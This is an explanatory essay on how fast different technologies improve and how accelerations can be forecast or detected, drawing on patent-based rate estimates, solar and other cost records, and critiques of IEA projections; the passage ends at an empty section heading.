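# Uneven rates of technological change: how to forecast, detect and respond to them

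## What it means for one technology to advance faster than others

Technologies improve at very different speeds. Between the 1970s and the early 2000s, the number of transistors on a processor chip doubled about every two years, while the energy stored in a kilogram of battery took about ten years to double. Such differences often hold steady for decades, and industries plan around them. Occasionally, though, one field makes decades of ordinary progress in a few years, while related technologies, and the laws and organisations that have to deal with the results, change no faster than before. Engineers and economists have measured rates of technological improvement since the 1930s. Forecasters and, lately, AI researchers want to know whether anyone can predict such an acceleration, or at least recognise it early enough to act.

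### Domains, rates and doubling times

"Technology" is too vague a term for measuring rates of improvement, so *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses the technological domain as its unit. A domain is a set of devices or methods that perform one function using one recognisable body of knowledge. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017) divides energy storage, which is a single function, into batteries, capacitors and flywheels because each rests on different science.

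A domain also needs a measure of performance. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, build theirs from whatever affects a buyer's decision, such as watts per dollar for solar panels. They then collect values over many years and fit an exponential curve:

Q(t) = Q0·exp(kt)

Here Q0 is performance at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k determines how steeply the curve rises. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, the curve is a straight line with slope k. The yearly improvement rate in percent is 100·(exp(k) − 1), and the doubling time is ln 2 / k, or about 0.69/k.

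*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) gives k for each domain. The table converts five of these values.

| Domain | Measure | k | Improvement per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunication | data rate × distance, per dollar | 0.651 | 92% | 1.1 years |
| Integrated circuits | transistors per chip | 0.363 | 44% | 1.9 years |
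| Batteries | watt-hours per kilogram | 0.070 | 7.3% | 9.9 years |
| Electric motors | watts per kilogram | 0.031 | 3.1% | 22 years |
| Hybrid corn | bushels per acre | 0.012 | 1.2% | 58 years |

In slow domains, k and the yearly percentage are nearly equal, but in fast ones they are not. Researchers often write k as a percentage, so a reader can easily mistake optical telecommunication's k of 65% for its yearly improvement, which is 92%. Falling costs can cause similar confusion. If a price halves every year, a dollar buys twice as much each year, so a 50% fall in cost is a 100% improvement.

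The historical data are also less regular than the straight line. Triulzi and Magee fit only the record-breaking values, which cannot go down. Singh and colleagues, summarising earlier statistical work, describe long-run trends as random walks around an exponential, in which good and bad years push performance off its path and nothing in particular pulls it back. Several good years in a row may therefore be luck, which makes a real change of pace hard to confirm early on.

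### Four patterns that look alike

Someone who reads that a technology is "racing ahead" may be reading about any of four different things.

A domain may always have been faster than others. Chips and batteries each kept roughly to their own k, yet the gap between them grew by a factor of about 19 every decade, because exp((0.363 − 0.070) × 10) is about 19. A growing gap is a divergence, and it can occur without either domain changing pace. Basnet and Magee offer a partial explanation of why some domains stay slow. When a change to one component forces changes in several others, engineers have to keep adjusting them until the whole device works again, and many attempted improvements fail. Chip designers can largely avoid this by isolating components from each other, which is usually not possible in machines that handle a lot of power. Basnet and Magee counted six words that signal such conflicts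 in the patents of 27 domains, and found a correlation of 0.56 between the improvement rate and the inverse of the count, which accounts for about a third of the variation.

A speed-up is a lasting rise in k, a domain's own improvement rate. Computing is the standard example. Nordhaus (2001) estimates in *The Progress of Computing* that efficiency improved by "perhaps a factor of ten" in the century before the Second World War, and that computer power then grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001.

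Anyone who takes a plateau as a technology's old rate of progress will mistake the end of the plateau for a dramatic acceleration. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) identifies 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus across eleven data series. AI Impacts judged these by eye, without statistical tests, so the counts are rough.

In a jump, the measure rises far above its earlier trend in a single step, and progress may then continue at the old slope. In the formula, Q0 changes but k may stay the same. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima weighed between four and five tonnes and released as much energy as roughly 15,000 tonnes of TNT, some 3,000 times its own weight. Chemical explosives had not been gradually approaching that ratio.

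In a general acceleration, many domains speed up together. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) describes one in American manufacturing. For about three decades, output relative to the capital and labour used had grown by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and 13 of 14 major industry groups accelerated. The exception, transport equipment, had already had an exceptional decade. The economist Arnold Harberger compared broad growth to yeast, which makes everything rise evenly, and scattered growth to mushrooms, which come up in different places for many separate reasons. David and Wright classify the 1920s as yeast. But the rise was not equal across the economy. Over the decade, productivity grew 76% in manufacturing and 14% on farms.

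The cause is less settled. David and Wright attribute much of the growth to electric power. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, re-estimated American productivity for 1899–1941 with better data on workers' education and more sectors. They agree that growth was broadly based, but they find that it was slower, and they reject the claim that spillovers from electricity drove it. Growth across many sectors is therefore poor evidence, by itself, of a single common cause.

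### How many old years fit in a new one

Suppose a field that has been improving by 5% a year starts improving by 50% a year. Because growth compounds, the two rates should be compared by the ratio of their logarithms, ln 1.5 / ln 1.05, which is about 8.3, rather than by dividing 50 by 5. This ratio is the compression factor, the number of years of progress at the old rate that the field now makes in each calendar year. A century of improvement at 5% a year multiplies performance by about 130. At 50% a year, the same improvement takes 100·ln 1.05 / ln 1.5, or about 12 years.

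Nordhaus's figures can be used to do the same calculation for a real case. Computing improved by "perhaps a factor of ten" in the century before 1940, or about 2.3% a year, and by 55% a year afterwards. That gives a compression factor of 19, so computing after 1940 repeated the previous century's improvement about every five years. But the factor of ten is a rough estimate. If the true figure was twentyfold, the compression factor drops to 15, and if it was fivefold, it rises to 27. The old rate will often be the least reliable part of such calculations, since few people carefully measure something that is barely changing.

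The compression factor compares a field's rate of progress with its own past rate. On a logarithmic scale, chips improve about five times as fast as batteries, but both improve at a steady rate, and the ratio between them doesn't measure whether either has sped up.

### Why rates in different domains are hard to compare

Every k in the table above is a rate per year, but the underlying measures, which range from transistors to bushels, differ in more than their units. Triulzi and Magee's measure for 3D printing multiplies printing speed by build volume and divides by layer thickness, machine size and cost. Its k is 0.376, slightly above that of chips. When quantities multiply, their rates add, so five quantities each improving by less than 8% a year, roughly the pace of batteries, would be enough to produce it. A buyer may value the combination, but a measure that combines several quantities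 can grow much faster than any one of them.

Lamps are a clearer example. In the same data, LEDs have a k of 0.362 and incandescent bulbs 0.045, an eightfold difference. But the LED figure is for light per lamp, which a manufacturer can raise by building a bigger lamp, while the incandescent figure is for light per dollar.

Within a domain, the choice of performance measure generally has little effect on the estimated rate of improvement. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) draws on 71 measures in 28 domains and reports similar yearly rates whether performance is per dollar or per unit of something else, such as volume. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the later version of his study, Nordhaus puts the total gain since manual calculation at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the standard.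 The top of that range is 45 times the bottom, but the average yearly rates differ by only about 13%, because they depend on the logarithm of the total gain. Measuring performance at all did make a large difference. Nordhaus found markedly larger price declines than official statistics, which typically tracked components and other inputs.

Researchers also choose where to draw the boundary of a domain. Guo, Park and Magee (2016), in *Decomposition and Analysis of Technological domains for better understanding of Technological Structure*, point out that a domain such as batteries contains several types of battery, and that how a researcher sees progress depends on where they draw the boundary. A fast-improving subtype within a slow domain can go unnoticed for years.

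Rates can be compared only where measurements exist, and people notice the fast technologies. Christopher Magee, the MIT engineer behind much of this work, told MIT News that "a lot of things" were not moving as fast as Moore's law, the observation that transistor counts double at a regular interval. He said he set out to measure them. Singh and colleagues estimate that the domains with reliable measurements hold less than 15% of American patents. In large fields such as software and clinical medicine, researchers have rarely if ever made the long series of measurements needed to calculate a rate.

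Because of this selection bias, a collection of famous trends makes technology as a whole appear to advance faster than it does. Later, the same collection can make technology appear to stall, because measures that became famous for an exceptional run will on average do worse afterwards. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, examined one suspected stall, a slowdown in digital progress that might explain the weak productivity growth of many countries since the mid-2000s. They found that the cost of computing kept falling rapidly and that its decline slowed only from the mid-2010s, about a decade too late to have started the weak growth.

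### A century in ten years

So far the comparison has been between technologies. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, compare technology with the people who have to cope with it. They ask the reader to imagine everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months and ends with the atom bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. (MacAskill and Moorhouse also have a quantitative model of how AI could bring such a decade about.)

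Taken literally, though, the compressed history is harmless, as they say. If Kennedy's thoughts, the ships' engines and the diplomats' cables all ran ten times faster, 31 hours would allow as much deliberation as thirteen days did. Every rate would be multiplied by ten, so the ratio between any two would stay the same. The 20 minutes seem alarming only if one imagines Kennedy thinking at his usual speed.

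Speeding everything up by the same factor would change nothing only if nature sped up too, and no inventor or government could bring that about. Speeding up all human activity equally would still change the course of events, because natural processes would keep their old pace. An economy running ten times as fast would burn a century's fuel in a decade, but the oceans would absorb carbon dioxide no faster and wheat would take just as long to grow.

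MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that speeding technology up amounts to slowing down whatever does not speed up with it, which they call asymmetric acceleration. They illustrate it by imagining that the century keeps its full length and all its inventions, but people are awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Human thought and learning are hard to accelerate, and many institutions have fixed schedules. For example, the American drug regulator, the FDA, must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. This may be why its meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The compression factor measures how far a fixed schedule falls behind. If a field's rate of progress rises from 5% to 50% a year, the field will make 25 years of progress at the old rate in the three years an agency needs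 to write a rule.

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that fast progress is worse on balance, and they allow that AI advisers could help people decide. But people who were awake for only 100 minutes a day, as in the sleepy century, would also do less research, build fewer factories and take longer to learn new tools. This would delay the inventions, which the thought experiment assumes arrive on schedule. In practice, slow human processes both hold technology back and make it harder to keep up with, and how far the first effect offsets the second is an empirical question.

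### Bottlenecks and leading indicators

A bottleneck is a slow step that limits the speed of a whole process, no matter how fast the other steps become. Suppose a drug needs four years of laboratory design and six years of trials. If chemists could do the design in an afternoon, the trials would still take six years, so the process would be less than twice as fast.

According to David and Wright, existing factory buildings slowed electrification. Owners had serviceable plants laid out around shafts and belts for water or steam power, and replacing them did not pay. Many attached electric motors to the old shafting instead. Firms did not widely give each machine its own motor until they built new plants in the 1920s, which permitted single-storey buildings and a quicker flow of materials. Electricity's share of manufacturing power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929, decades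 after the technology had become available.

A leading indicator is a measure that moves before the change it is meant to signal. In hindsight, the price of purchased electricity looks like one, because it fell substantially in real terms between 1914 and 1917, a few years before productivity surged. But that inference is shaky. David and Wright attribute part of the surge to a separate upheaval in the labour market, where the end of mass immigration helped to push real hourly wages 50 to 70% above their level of a decade earlier. If Bakker and colleagues are right about spillovers, cheap power explains even less of the surge. Many other prices also fell in those years without a surge following. Before relying on an indicator, a forecaster would have to name it in advance and count its false alarms.

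## Solar panels, coal and nuclear power: rates compared from cost records

Cost records for several ways of generating electricity go back decades, so they can be used to test whether a trend continues after someone has identified it. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) begins with three of them. In 1956 a solar module cost $256 per watt of output in full sunlight, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 the price had fallen about 2,330-fold, to $0.82 per watt. Over 150 years the inflation-adjusted price of coal varied within a factor of about three and ended up roughly where it had been in 1890. The cost of nuclear electricity has generally risen since the first commercial plant opened in 1956, by a factor of two or three.

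Coal costs have stayed roughly flat despite technical progress. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) explain in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that fossil fuel companies have become much better at finding and extracting fuel, but they use up the accessible deposits first, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal power, so building cheaper power stations can lower that cost only so far. Farmer and Lafond calculate that even doubling the efficiency of a typical coal plant would be a one-off gain, which solar modules match in about seven and a half years.

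The coal figures are for fuel, the nuclear figures are for electricity at the plant, and the solar figures are for the panel alone, without installation or storage. These records show how fast each cost changed, but not which source is cheapest.

Solar modules have kept getting cheaper, though how much cheaper depends on where they are sold. The benchmark price for Chinese exports was $0.106 per watt in November 2026, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026). The cheapest type sold in Europe averaged about $0.128 in PV Tech's *European PV module prices inch downwards in September* (2026). American buyers paid a median of $0.28 early that year, which pv magazine's *US solar module prices face upward pressure* (2026) attributes to trade enforcement and rules on foreign suppliers. Low prices can also overstate technical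 progress. Shanghai Metals Market's *Inventory Replenishment and High Production Pressure Cause Module Prices to Loosen Again* (2026) describes high inventories and prices close to most manufacturers' cash costs, so part of the recent low comes from oversupply.

### Does cost follow time or production?

Forecasters mostly use one of two rules for falling costs. Moore's law, in its general form, applies to cost the exponential curve that Benson and Magee fit to performance:

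p(t) = p0·exp(μt)

The rate μ is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. It ties cost to cumulative production, the number of units ever made:

p = B·x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, B is a constant and w measures how strongly cost responds to x. Every doubling of x lowers cost by the same fraction. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimate that w is 0.38 for solar modules, so each doubling makes them about 23% cheaper.

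Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast whenever cumulative production, x, grows exponentially. If x = x0·exp(rt), Wright's law becomes a constant times exp(−wrt), which is Moore's law with μ = −wr. For solar, the log of cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year. Multiplying this by the exponent w, 0.38, gives a yearly fall in log cost of 0.121, and fitting Moore's law directly to the same data also gives 0.121. The effects of production and time are even harder to separate because cumulative production is smoother than yearly production, since one bad year barely changes the total.

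Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such laws on 62 technologies by hindcasting. They fitted each law to the data up to some past year, forecast the later years, and checked the forecasts against what happened. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. A law based only on each year's production, which captures economies of scale but not accumulated experience, did worse at short horizons. A law that combined time with cumulative production fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

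Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison of Moore's law and Wright's law on 51 technologies. For the Wright's law forecasts they used actual future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess, yet these forecasts were only slightly better than those from Moore's law.

If factories began expanding output faster, costs would fall faster under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues had too few examples of such a change to test which forecast is better. The difference matters to governments because subsidising production can lower costs only if the relationship in Wright's law is causal. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this. Cheaper panels also sell better, so falling costs probably cause some of the growth in production.

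### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

Farmer and Lafond took the simpler of the two laws and asked how wrong its forecasts are likely to be. Their model describes the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. For solar, μ is −0.10 and K is 0.15, so the price should rise in about one year in four even if the long-run trend continues. As in the random walks that Singh and colleagues describe, a shock shifts all later costs. The more common method, fitting a straight line, instead assumes that cost returns to the line after a bad year.

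To estimate the drift, a forecaster averages the last m yearly changes. The intermediate values cancel out, leaving only the first and last costs divided by the number of years between them. The forecast extends that average from the latest cost. For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The first term is the accumulation of new shocks. The second comes from misjudging the drift, a mistake that grows with every year the forecaster extends the line. With five yearly changes to go on, the two terms are equal five years ahead. Twenty years ahead they are 20 and 80, so most of the expected squared error comes from having got the trend wrong. With 33 yearly changes, as for solar, the second term is only 12 at twenty years. (Farmer and Lafond add a correction because K is also an estimate, which matters mainly when m is small.)

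The study started with 66 technologies, including transistors and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, it made forecasts as if from past years, fitting the model to six years of costs and predicting the rest of the record up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. Each error was divided by the technology's own estimated noise so that errors for products as different as milk and memory chips could be compared.

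The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to good years tending to follow good years. They let a fraction θ of each shock carry over into the next year's change, and θ = 0.63 matched the errors well. But the technologies' own records give an average θ of only about 0.25, which is too small to account for the errors. The higher value may also reflect something the model leaves out, such as occasional changes in the drift. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that their records are too short to show whether the model is correctly specified.

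Their forecasts improved as they used more history, up to the 16 years they tested. This is evidence against frequent accelerations, because older data would have made the forecasts worse if improvement rates changed often. But they used complete records to choose the 53 technologies, and they excluded 13 others, including nuclear power. So the finding applies to technologies that turned out to improve, and someone in 1970 could not have known which those would be.

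The model gives about a 5% probability that solar modules will cost as much in 2030 as they did in 2013. Putting Farmer and Lafond's values into their formula gives a median for 2030 of about $0.15 per watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.20. Chinese export prices are already below that median in 2026. They are only about one standard deviation below the model's median for 2026, though, which is well within the random variation the model allows for.

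The same method gives the probability that one technology undercuts another. Suppose a rival cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and, like coal, isn't getting cheaper. Solar has to close a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10, in log cost. At 0.10 a year this takes 11 years. The probability that solar is cheaper after τ years is

Φ((0.10·τ − 1.10) / s)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and s, the standard deviation of the forecast gap, combines the uncertainty about both technologies and grows with τ. The probability reaches 50% in 2024. By 2033 it is about 78% if the rival's cost never varies, and 71% if that cost is as noisy as solar's. Noise in the rival's cost makes the outcome less certain but doesn't move the expected crossing date.

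### How long a speed-up takes to show

Suppose solar's yearly fall in log cost doubled from 0.10 to 0.20, a compression factor of two. Someone watching prices would average the yearly changes since the speed-up and compare them with the old rate. With independent yearly noise K, the standard error of an average over n years is K/√n. A common threshold for calling a difference real is two standard errors. To separate two rates that differ by d, one therefore needs

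n = (2K/d)²

For solar, with noise of K = 0.15 and an improvement rate of d = 0.10 a year, a doubling of the rate would take nine years to detect. By then the price would be about 59% below the old trend. If the noise were 0.05, one year would be enough. Real technologies cover much of this range. Acrylic fibre improved at the same rate as solar, but its noise was only 0.06, so a doubling would have shown within two years.

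Nine years is optimistic for solar because the calculation assumes that the old rate is known exactly and that shocks are independent. The figures in the table relax both assumptions by using 33 years of earlier data and Lafond and colleagues' simplified correction for carry-over between shocks.

| Assumptions, for a change from 0.10 to 0.20 | Years of new data needed |
|---|---|
| Noise 0.05, old rate known exactly, independent shocks | 1 |
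| Noise 0.15, old rate known exactly, independent shocks | 9 |
| Noise 0.15, old rate estimated from 33 years | about 12 |
| Noise 0.15, old rate known exactly, carry-over θ = 0.63 | about 17 |
| Noise 0.15, old rate estimated from 33 years, θ = 0.63 | about 36 |

The last figure may be too pessimistic, since solar's own record shows almost no carry-over (its estimated θ is 0.05). A short history is a more serious problem. If the old rate comes from nine or fewer years of data, it is too uncertain for any amount of new data to separate the two rates at this threshold.

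The calculation also assumes that the observer knows when the speed-up began and is watching only one technology. Someone who checked 53 steady technologies against this threshold would expect about one false alarm from random variation. The average result reaches two standard errors after nine years, so in half of all cases a real speed-up would still be below the threshold at that point.

Larger accelerations can be detected much sooner. If the yearly fall tripled to 0.30 and the noise stayed at 0.15, detection would take just over two years. But Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are generally noisier, so the noise may well rise with the rate.

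The fall in solar prices may have sped up. Between 2013 and late 2026, the log price fell by about 0.16 a year, from $0.82 in Farmer and Lafond's data to $0.106 in the Chinese export benchmark. That is 0.06 a year faster than the old rate, but the standard error over 13 years is 0.04, so the difference is only about one and a half standard errors. Adjusting for inflation would widen the difference, but the two prices come from different sources, which can easily make the rate appear to change, and oversupply has pushed the later price down. Longer series also combine sources. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) uses one source up to 2003, another up to 2009, and a third, based on modules sold in Europe, since then.

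If Wright's law is causal, production figures could give an earlier warning. Lafond and colleagues estimate that yearly solar production grows by 0.315 a year in logarithms, with noise of 0.202. By the same formula, a doubling of that growth rate would be visible in under two years. Cumulative production would take somewhat longer to reach the new pace, and costs would then start to fall faster. The warning would be reliable only if the relationship between production and cost stayed the same after the change.

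### What experts and agencies expected of solar

The cost of solar power systems fell by 15% a year between 2010 and 2020. Way and colleagues compared this with 2,905 projections from nine teams that build integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and climate and inform the UN's climate panel. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Over a decade, costs fall by about 23% at 2.6% a year and by 80% at 15% a year.

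Many of these models do contain Wright's law, but their builders also limit how fast solar can spread and set floors below which its cost can't fall. They do this because falling costs increase deployment, which lowers costs again, and without limits the model may project solar farms being built faster than is physically possible. Way and colleagues show that real costs have repeatedly fallen below these floors, and they know of no evidence for having floors at all. Their own forecast for 2050, which has no floor, ranges from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour if the world deploys solar quickly.

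Way and colleagues also tested Wright's law, with error ranges, on past data for solar, wind and batteries, and most of the later costs fell inside the 95% ranges. Comparing these results with the older models somewhat favours Wright's law, because Way and colleagues gave their method the deployment that actually followed, whereas the modellers had to forecast deployment as well as cost. A better test is a forecast published in 2010 using the simple form of Wright's law. According to Way and colleagues, it came much closer to the 2020 cost of solar than any projection that the modelling teams or the International Energy Agency (IEA) made at the time.

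The IEA, which advises governments on energy, has attracted the most criticism, mainly for its projections of solar installations. Its *World Energy Outlooks* from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts of solar in 2015. The world actually added 50, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017) from Unearthed, Greenpeace's journalism site. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a well-known chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra, which shows the IEA raising its starting point every year to match the latest installations, then projecting roughly constant additions from there. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that the main scenario in the 2018 *Outlook* even had yearly additions declining until 2035.

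Campaigners and solar advocates made some of these comparisons, but academic researchers have since reached a similar conclusion. pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) summarises a review of the Outlooks from 1993 to 2022. The review found that even the most progressive scenarios greatly underestimated solar, while projections of total energy demand, which changes slowly, were largely accurate.

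The IEA replies that it makes no forecasts in the Outlook, as Carbon Brief's *‘Profound shifts’ underway in energy system, says IEA World Energy Outlook* notes, and Unearthed reports its argument that the main scenario only assesses where current policies lead. Builders of integrated assessment models likewise call their results "projections" to signal that they are not predictions. This is a reasonable defence of any single scenario, because if governments keep strengthening their policies, a scenario that holds policy fixed will come out too low without containing any mistake. It is a weaker defence of the whole series, because the gap was in the same direction for so many years that both the IEA and its readers could have corrected for it.

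The agency does publish forecasts in a separate yearly report on renewables, and it has also had to revise them sharply. Gabbatiss (2022) calculated in *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision* that in December 2022 the agency expected 76% more growth in renewable power than it had two years before. The IEA attributed the latest increase to high fossil fuel prices and to policies that governments introduced after Russia invaded Ukraine, which forecasters in 2020 could hardly have anticipated. In its 2025 Outlook, solar grows rapidly in every scenario, according to the IEA's *New podcast episode explores solar power's future growth*.

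*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a 2021 comparison of expert judgement with models based on Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. Every method, including the trend models, tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

The experts erred in the opposite direction on nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Extrapolation would not necessarily have done better, because nuclear output was growing quickly in the 1970s. Farmer and Lafond point out that a forecast made in 1980 from that growth alone would have been far more optimistic than one made in 2015.

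## The MIT survey that estimates improvement rates from patents

Long performance records like solar's exist for only about 30 domains, but patents cover nearly every field, and each one cites earlier inventions. Singh and colleagues, mostly at MIT, used those domains to learn what the patents of fast-improving technologies have in common. They then estimated an improvement rate for almost every domain in the American patent system.

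### What sets the patents of fast technologies apart

Benson and Magee compared ten patent statistics with improvement rates in 28 technology domains. The strongest correlation, 0.76, was with how often later patents cited a domain's patents within three years of publication. It stayed close to that when they repeatedly split the domains into random halves. The number of patents had a correlation of only 0.33 with the improvement rate, which could easily be chance, and how much the patents cited scientific literature had a correlation of 0.20.

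In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) replaced citation counts with centrality. A patent is central if many chains of citations, running from later patents back to earlier ones, pass through it. Because raw scores depend on a patent's age and the citation habits of its time, the researchers compared each score with the scores the same patent gets in 1,000 randomly rewired versions of the citation network, then ranked the result among patents from the same year. The final score lies between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. A domain's average centrality accounts for 64% of the variance in improvement rates.

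Singh and colleagues give two possible reasons for the link. A domain connected to central inventions may improve faster because it can borrow more advances from other fields, as chipmakers did when better lasers helped them to shrink circuits. But a technology may become central because it is already improving quickly and engineers elsewhere adopt it. If the second explanation is right, centrality rises only after a technology has started to improve quickly, and would be a poor leading indicator.

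### Sorting five million patents into domains

To apply this to all technologies, Singh and colleagues needed a list of domains. *Systems and Methods to Estimate Rate of Improvement for All Technologies* (2024), a patent application for the method, describes how they built one from two existing classifications. American patent classes mostly reflect an invention's function, while international classes mostly reflect the knowledge behind it. Each of the 284,472 pairings of an American class with an international class is therefore a candidate domain.

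Most pairs of classes are meaningless, so the method compares the number of patents each pair shares with the number expected by chance. The American class for internal-combustion engines contains 62,113 patents and the corresponding international class 35,318. If the two were unrelated, they would share about 430 of the 5,083,263 patents in the data. They share 20,575, so the pair counts as a domain. Image projectors and electrical switchboards would share about nine patents by chance but share only two, so the method discards that pair. It assigns any patent that falls into several overlaps to the largest one and drops overlaps with fewer than 100 patents. This leaves 1,757 domains, which contain 97% of the patents.

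The lower size limit and the breadth of the largest domains make new fields hard to detect. More than 11,000 overlaps have fewer than 100 patents, and the application acknowledges that some may be important emerging technologies. Together, the 114 domains with more than 10,000 patents apiece hold 56% of all patents. A fast-improving new branch within one of these domains would barely change the domain's average.

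### From centrality to an improvement rate

The last step is a regression on the 30 measured domains. It relates the logarithm of the observed improvement rate to X, the average centrality of a domain's patents three years after the patent office granted them:

K = exp(6.217·X − 4.974)

For a domain with an average centrality of 0.5, the estimated improvement rate is exp(−1.866), or about 15% a year. At 0.7, it is exp(−0.622), or about 54%. Each additional 0.1 of centrality multiplies the estimate by almost 1.9.

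Because the regression works with logarithms, the formula gives roughly a median. To estimate the mean, Singh and colleagues multiply by exp(σ²/2), where σ is the typical size of the regression's errors on the log scale. The fit in the patent application implies a σ of about 0.62 and a multiplier of about 1.21, which raises the two estimates to 19% and 65%.

K is the earlier k written as a percentage, so a K of 54% means that performance grows by 71% a year.

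### Which domains improve fastest

The study appeared as a preprint in 2020 and in a journal in 2021, with somewhat different figures. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports the journal figures. The slowest domain, at 2% a year, is mechanical skin treatment for hair removal and wrinkles. The fastest, at 216% a year, is "dynamic information exchange and support systems integrating multiple channels". More than 80% of domains improve by less than 25% a year. The domains that improve faster than computer chips are mostly software and algorithms.

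Secondary reports give different figures for the top rate. The think tank ITIF (2020), summarising the preprint, gives 288.8% for network management software. This is probably a misprint of 228.8%, because the patent application gives a maximum of 230%. The MIT News article also gives two thresholds for improving faster than chips, 42% in the text and 36.5% in a caption. This may be the confusion between k and yearly growth again, since 36.5% is close to the measured k for chips and 42% is close to the yearly gain from doubling every two years.

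The average can also mislead, because a small number of very fast software domains pull it up. Supply-Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021) quotes the journalist Christopher Mims as saying that robotics improves by 18.5% a year, slightly less than the average of 19%. But robotics is faster than most technologies, since more than 60% of domains in the preprint were below 12.5%, according to ITIF.

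The finding about software is the hardest to check, because none of the 30 training domains is software and the formula has to extrapolate. In Triulzi and Magee's data, only one training domain, electronic computation, has a centrality above 0.643, the level that gives an estimate of about 46% a year after the correction. For electronic computation, the patents gave an estimate of 102% a year, but the measured rate was 33%. The survey's top rate of 216% is more than three times the fastest measured rate in the training domains. Taken literally, it means that performance grows almost ninefold every year, or more than two billionfold in a decade. The patents suggest that software improves quickly, but the size of its lead is largely guesswork.

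### How far off an estimate can be

Triulzi and Magee list the measured rate of each training domain beside the rate estimated from its patents. The estimates in the table use an earlier version of the formula, which is based on the centrality of the patents that a domain's patents cite. All rates are values of k, expressed as percentages.

| Domain | Measured | Estimated from patents |
|---|---|---|
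| Optical telecommunication | 65.1 | 37.5 |
| Integrated circuits | 36.3 | 43.6 |
| Electronic computation | 33.0 | 102.0 |
| Genome sequencing | 29.3 | 12.4 |
| Solar panels | 9.5 | 16.1 |
| Batteries | 7.0 | 12.1 |
| Permanent magnets | 4.8 | 17.9 |
| Hybrid corn | 1.2 | 4.8 |

For 21 of the 30 domains, the estimate is within a factor of two of the measured rate. That is useful for telling very fast technologies from very slow ones, but the regression was fitted to these same domains. To choose the best predictor, Triulzi and Magee used a more demanding test. They repeatedly fitted the regression to a random half of the domains and predicted the rates of the other half.

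For a domain outside the training set, the fit in the patent application implies a 95% range from about 3.6 times below the estimate to 3.6 times above it. An estimate of 15% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 4%, slower than batteries, to 56%, faster than chips. This assumes that the new domain resembles the training set, which is doubtful for software.

The estimate for solar panels matches their price decline since 2013, about 16% a year in logarithms, better than it matches the older record. This is not good evidence of a successful forecast, because a few such matches are likely by chance among 30 domains, and the estimate from genome sequencing patents was less than half the rate already measured by 2004.

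The choice of formula matters most for individual domains. *Systems and Methods to Estimate Rate of Improvement for All Technologies* compares the survey's results with those from the earlier version based on cited patents. The average difference across the 1,757 domains is one percentage point, but the largest is 122 points.

Supply-Side Liberal recommended taking the estimates "with a grain of salt" and proposed testing them directly by picking domains at random and measuring their performance in detail. This would also avoid the bias towards famous technologies. Singh and colleagues have since turned the method into a search tool and founded a company, TechNext, to develop it. The patent application, published in November 2024, still describes a regression on the original 30 domains and patents up to June 2015, which leaves out almost all patents on large language models. Updating it would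 take more than adding new patents, because the American list of patent classes has not changed since May 2015.

### Why the survey cannot show a speed-up

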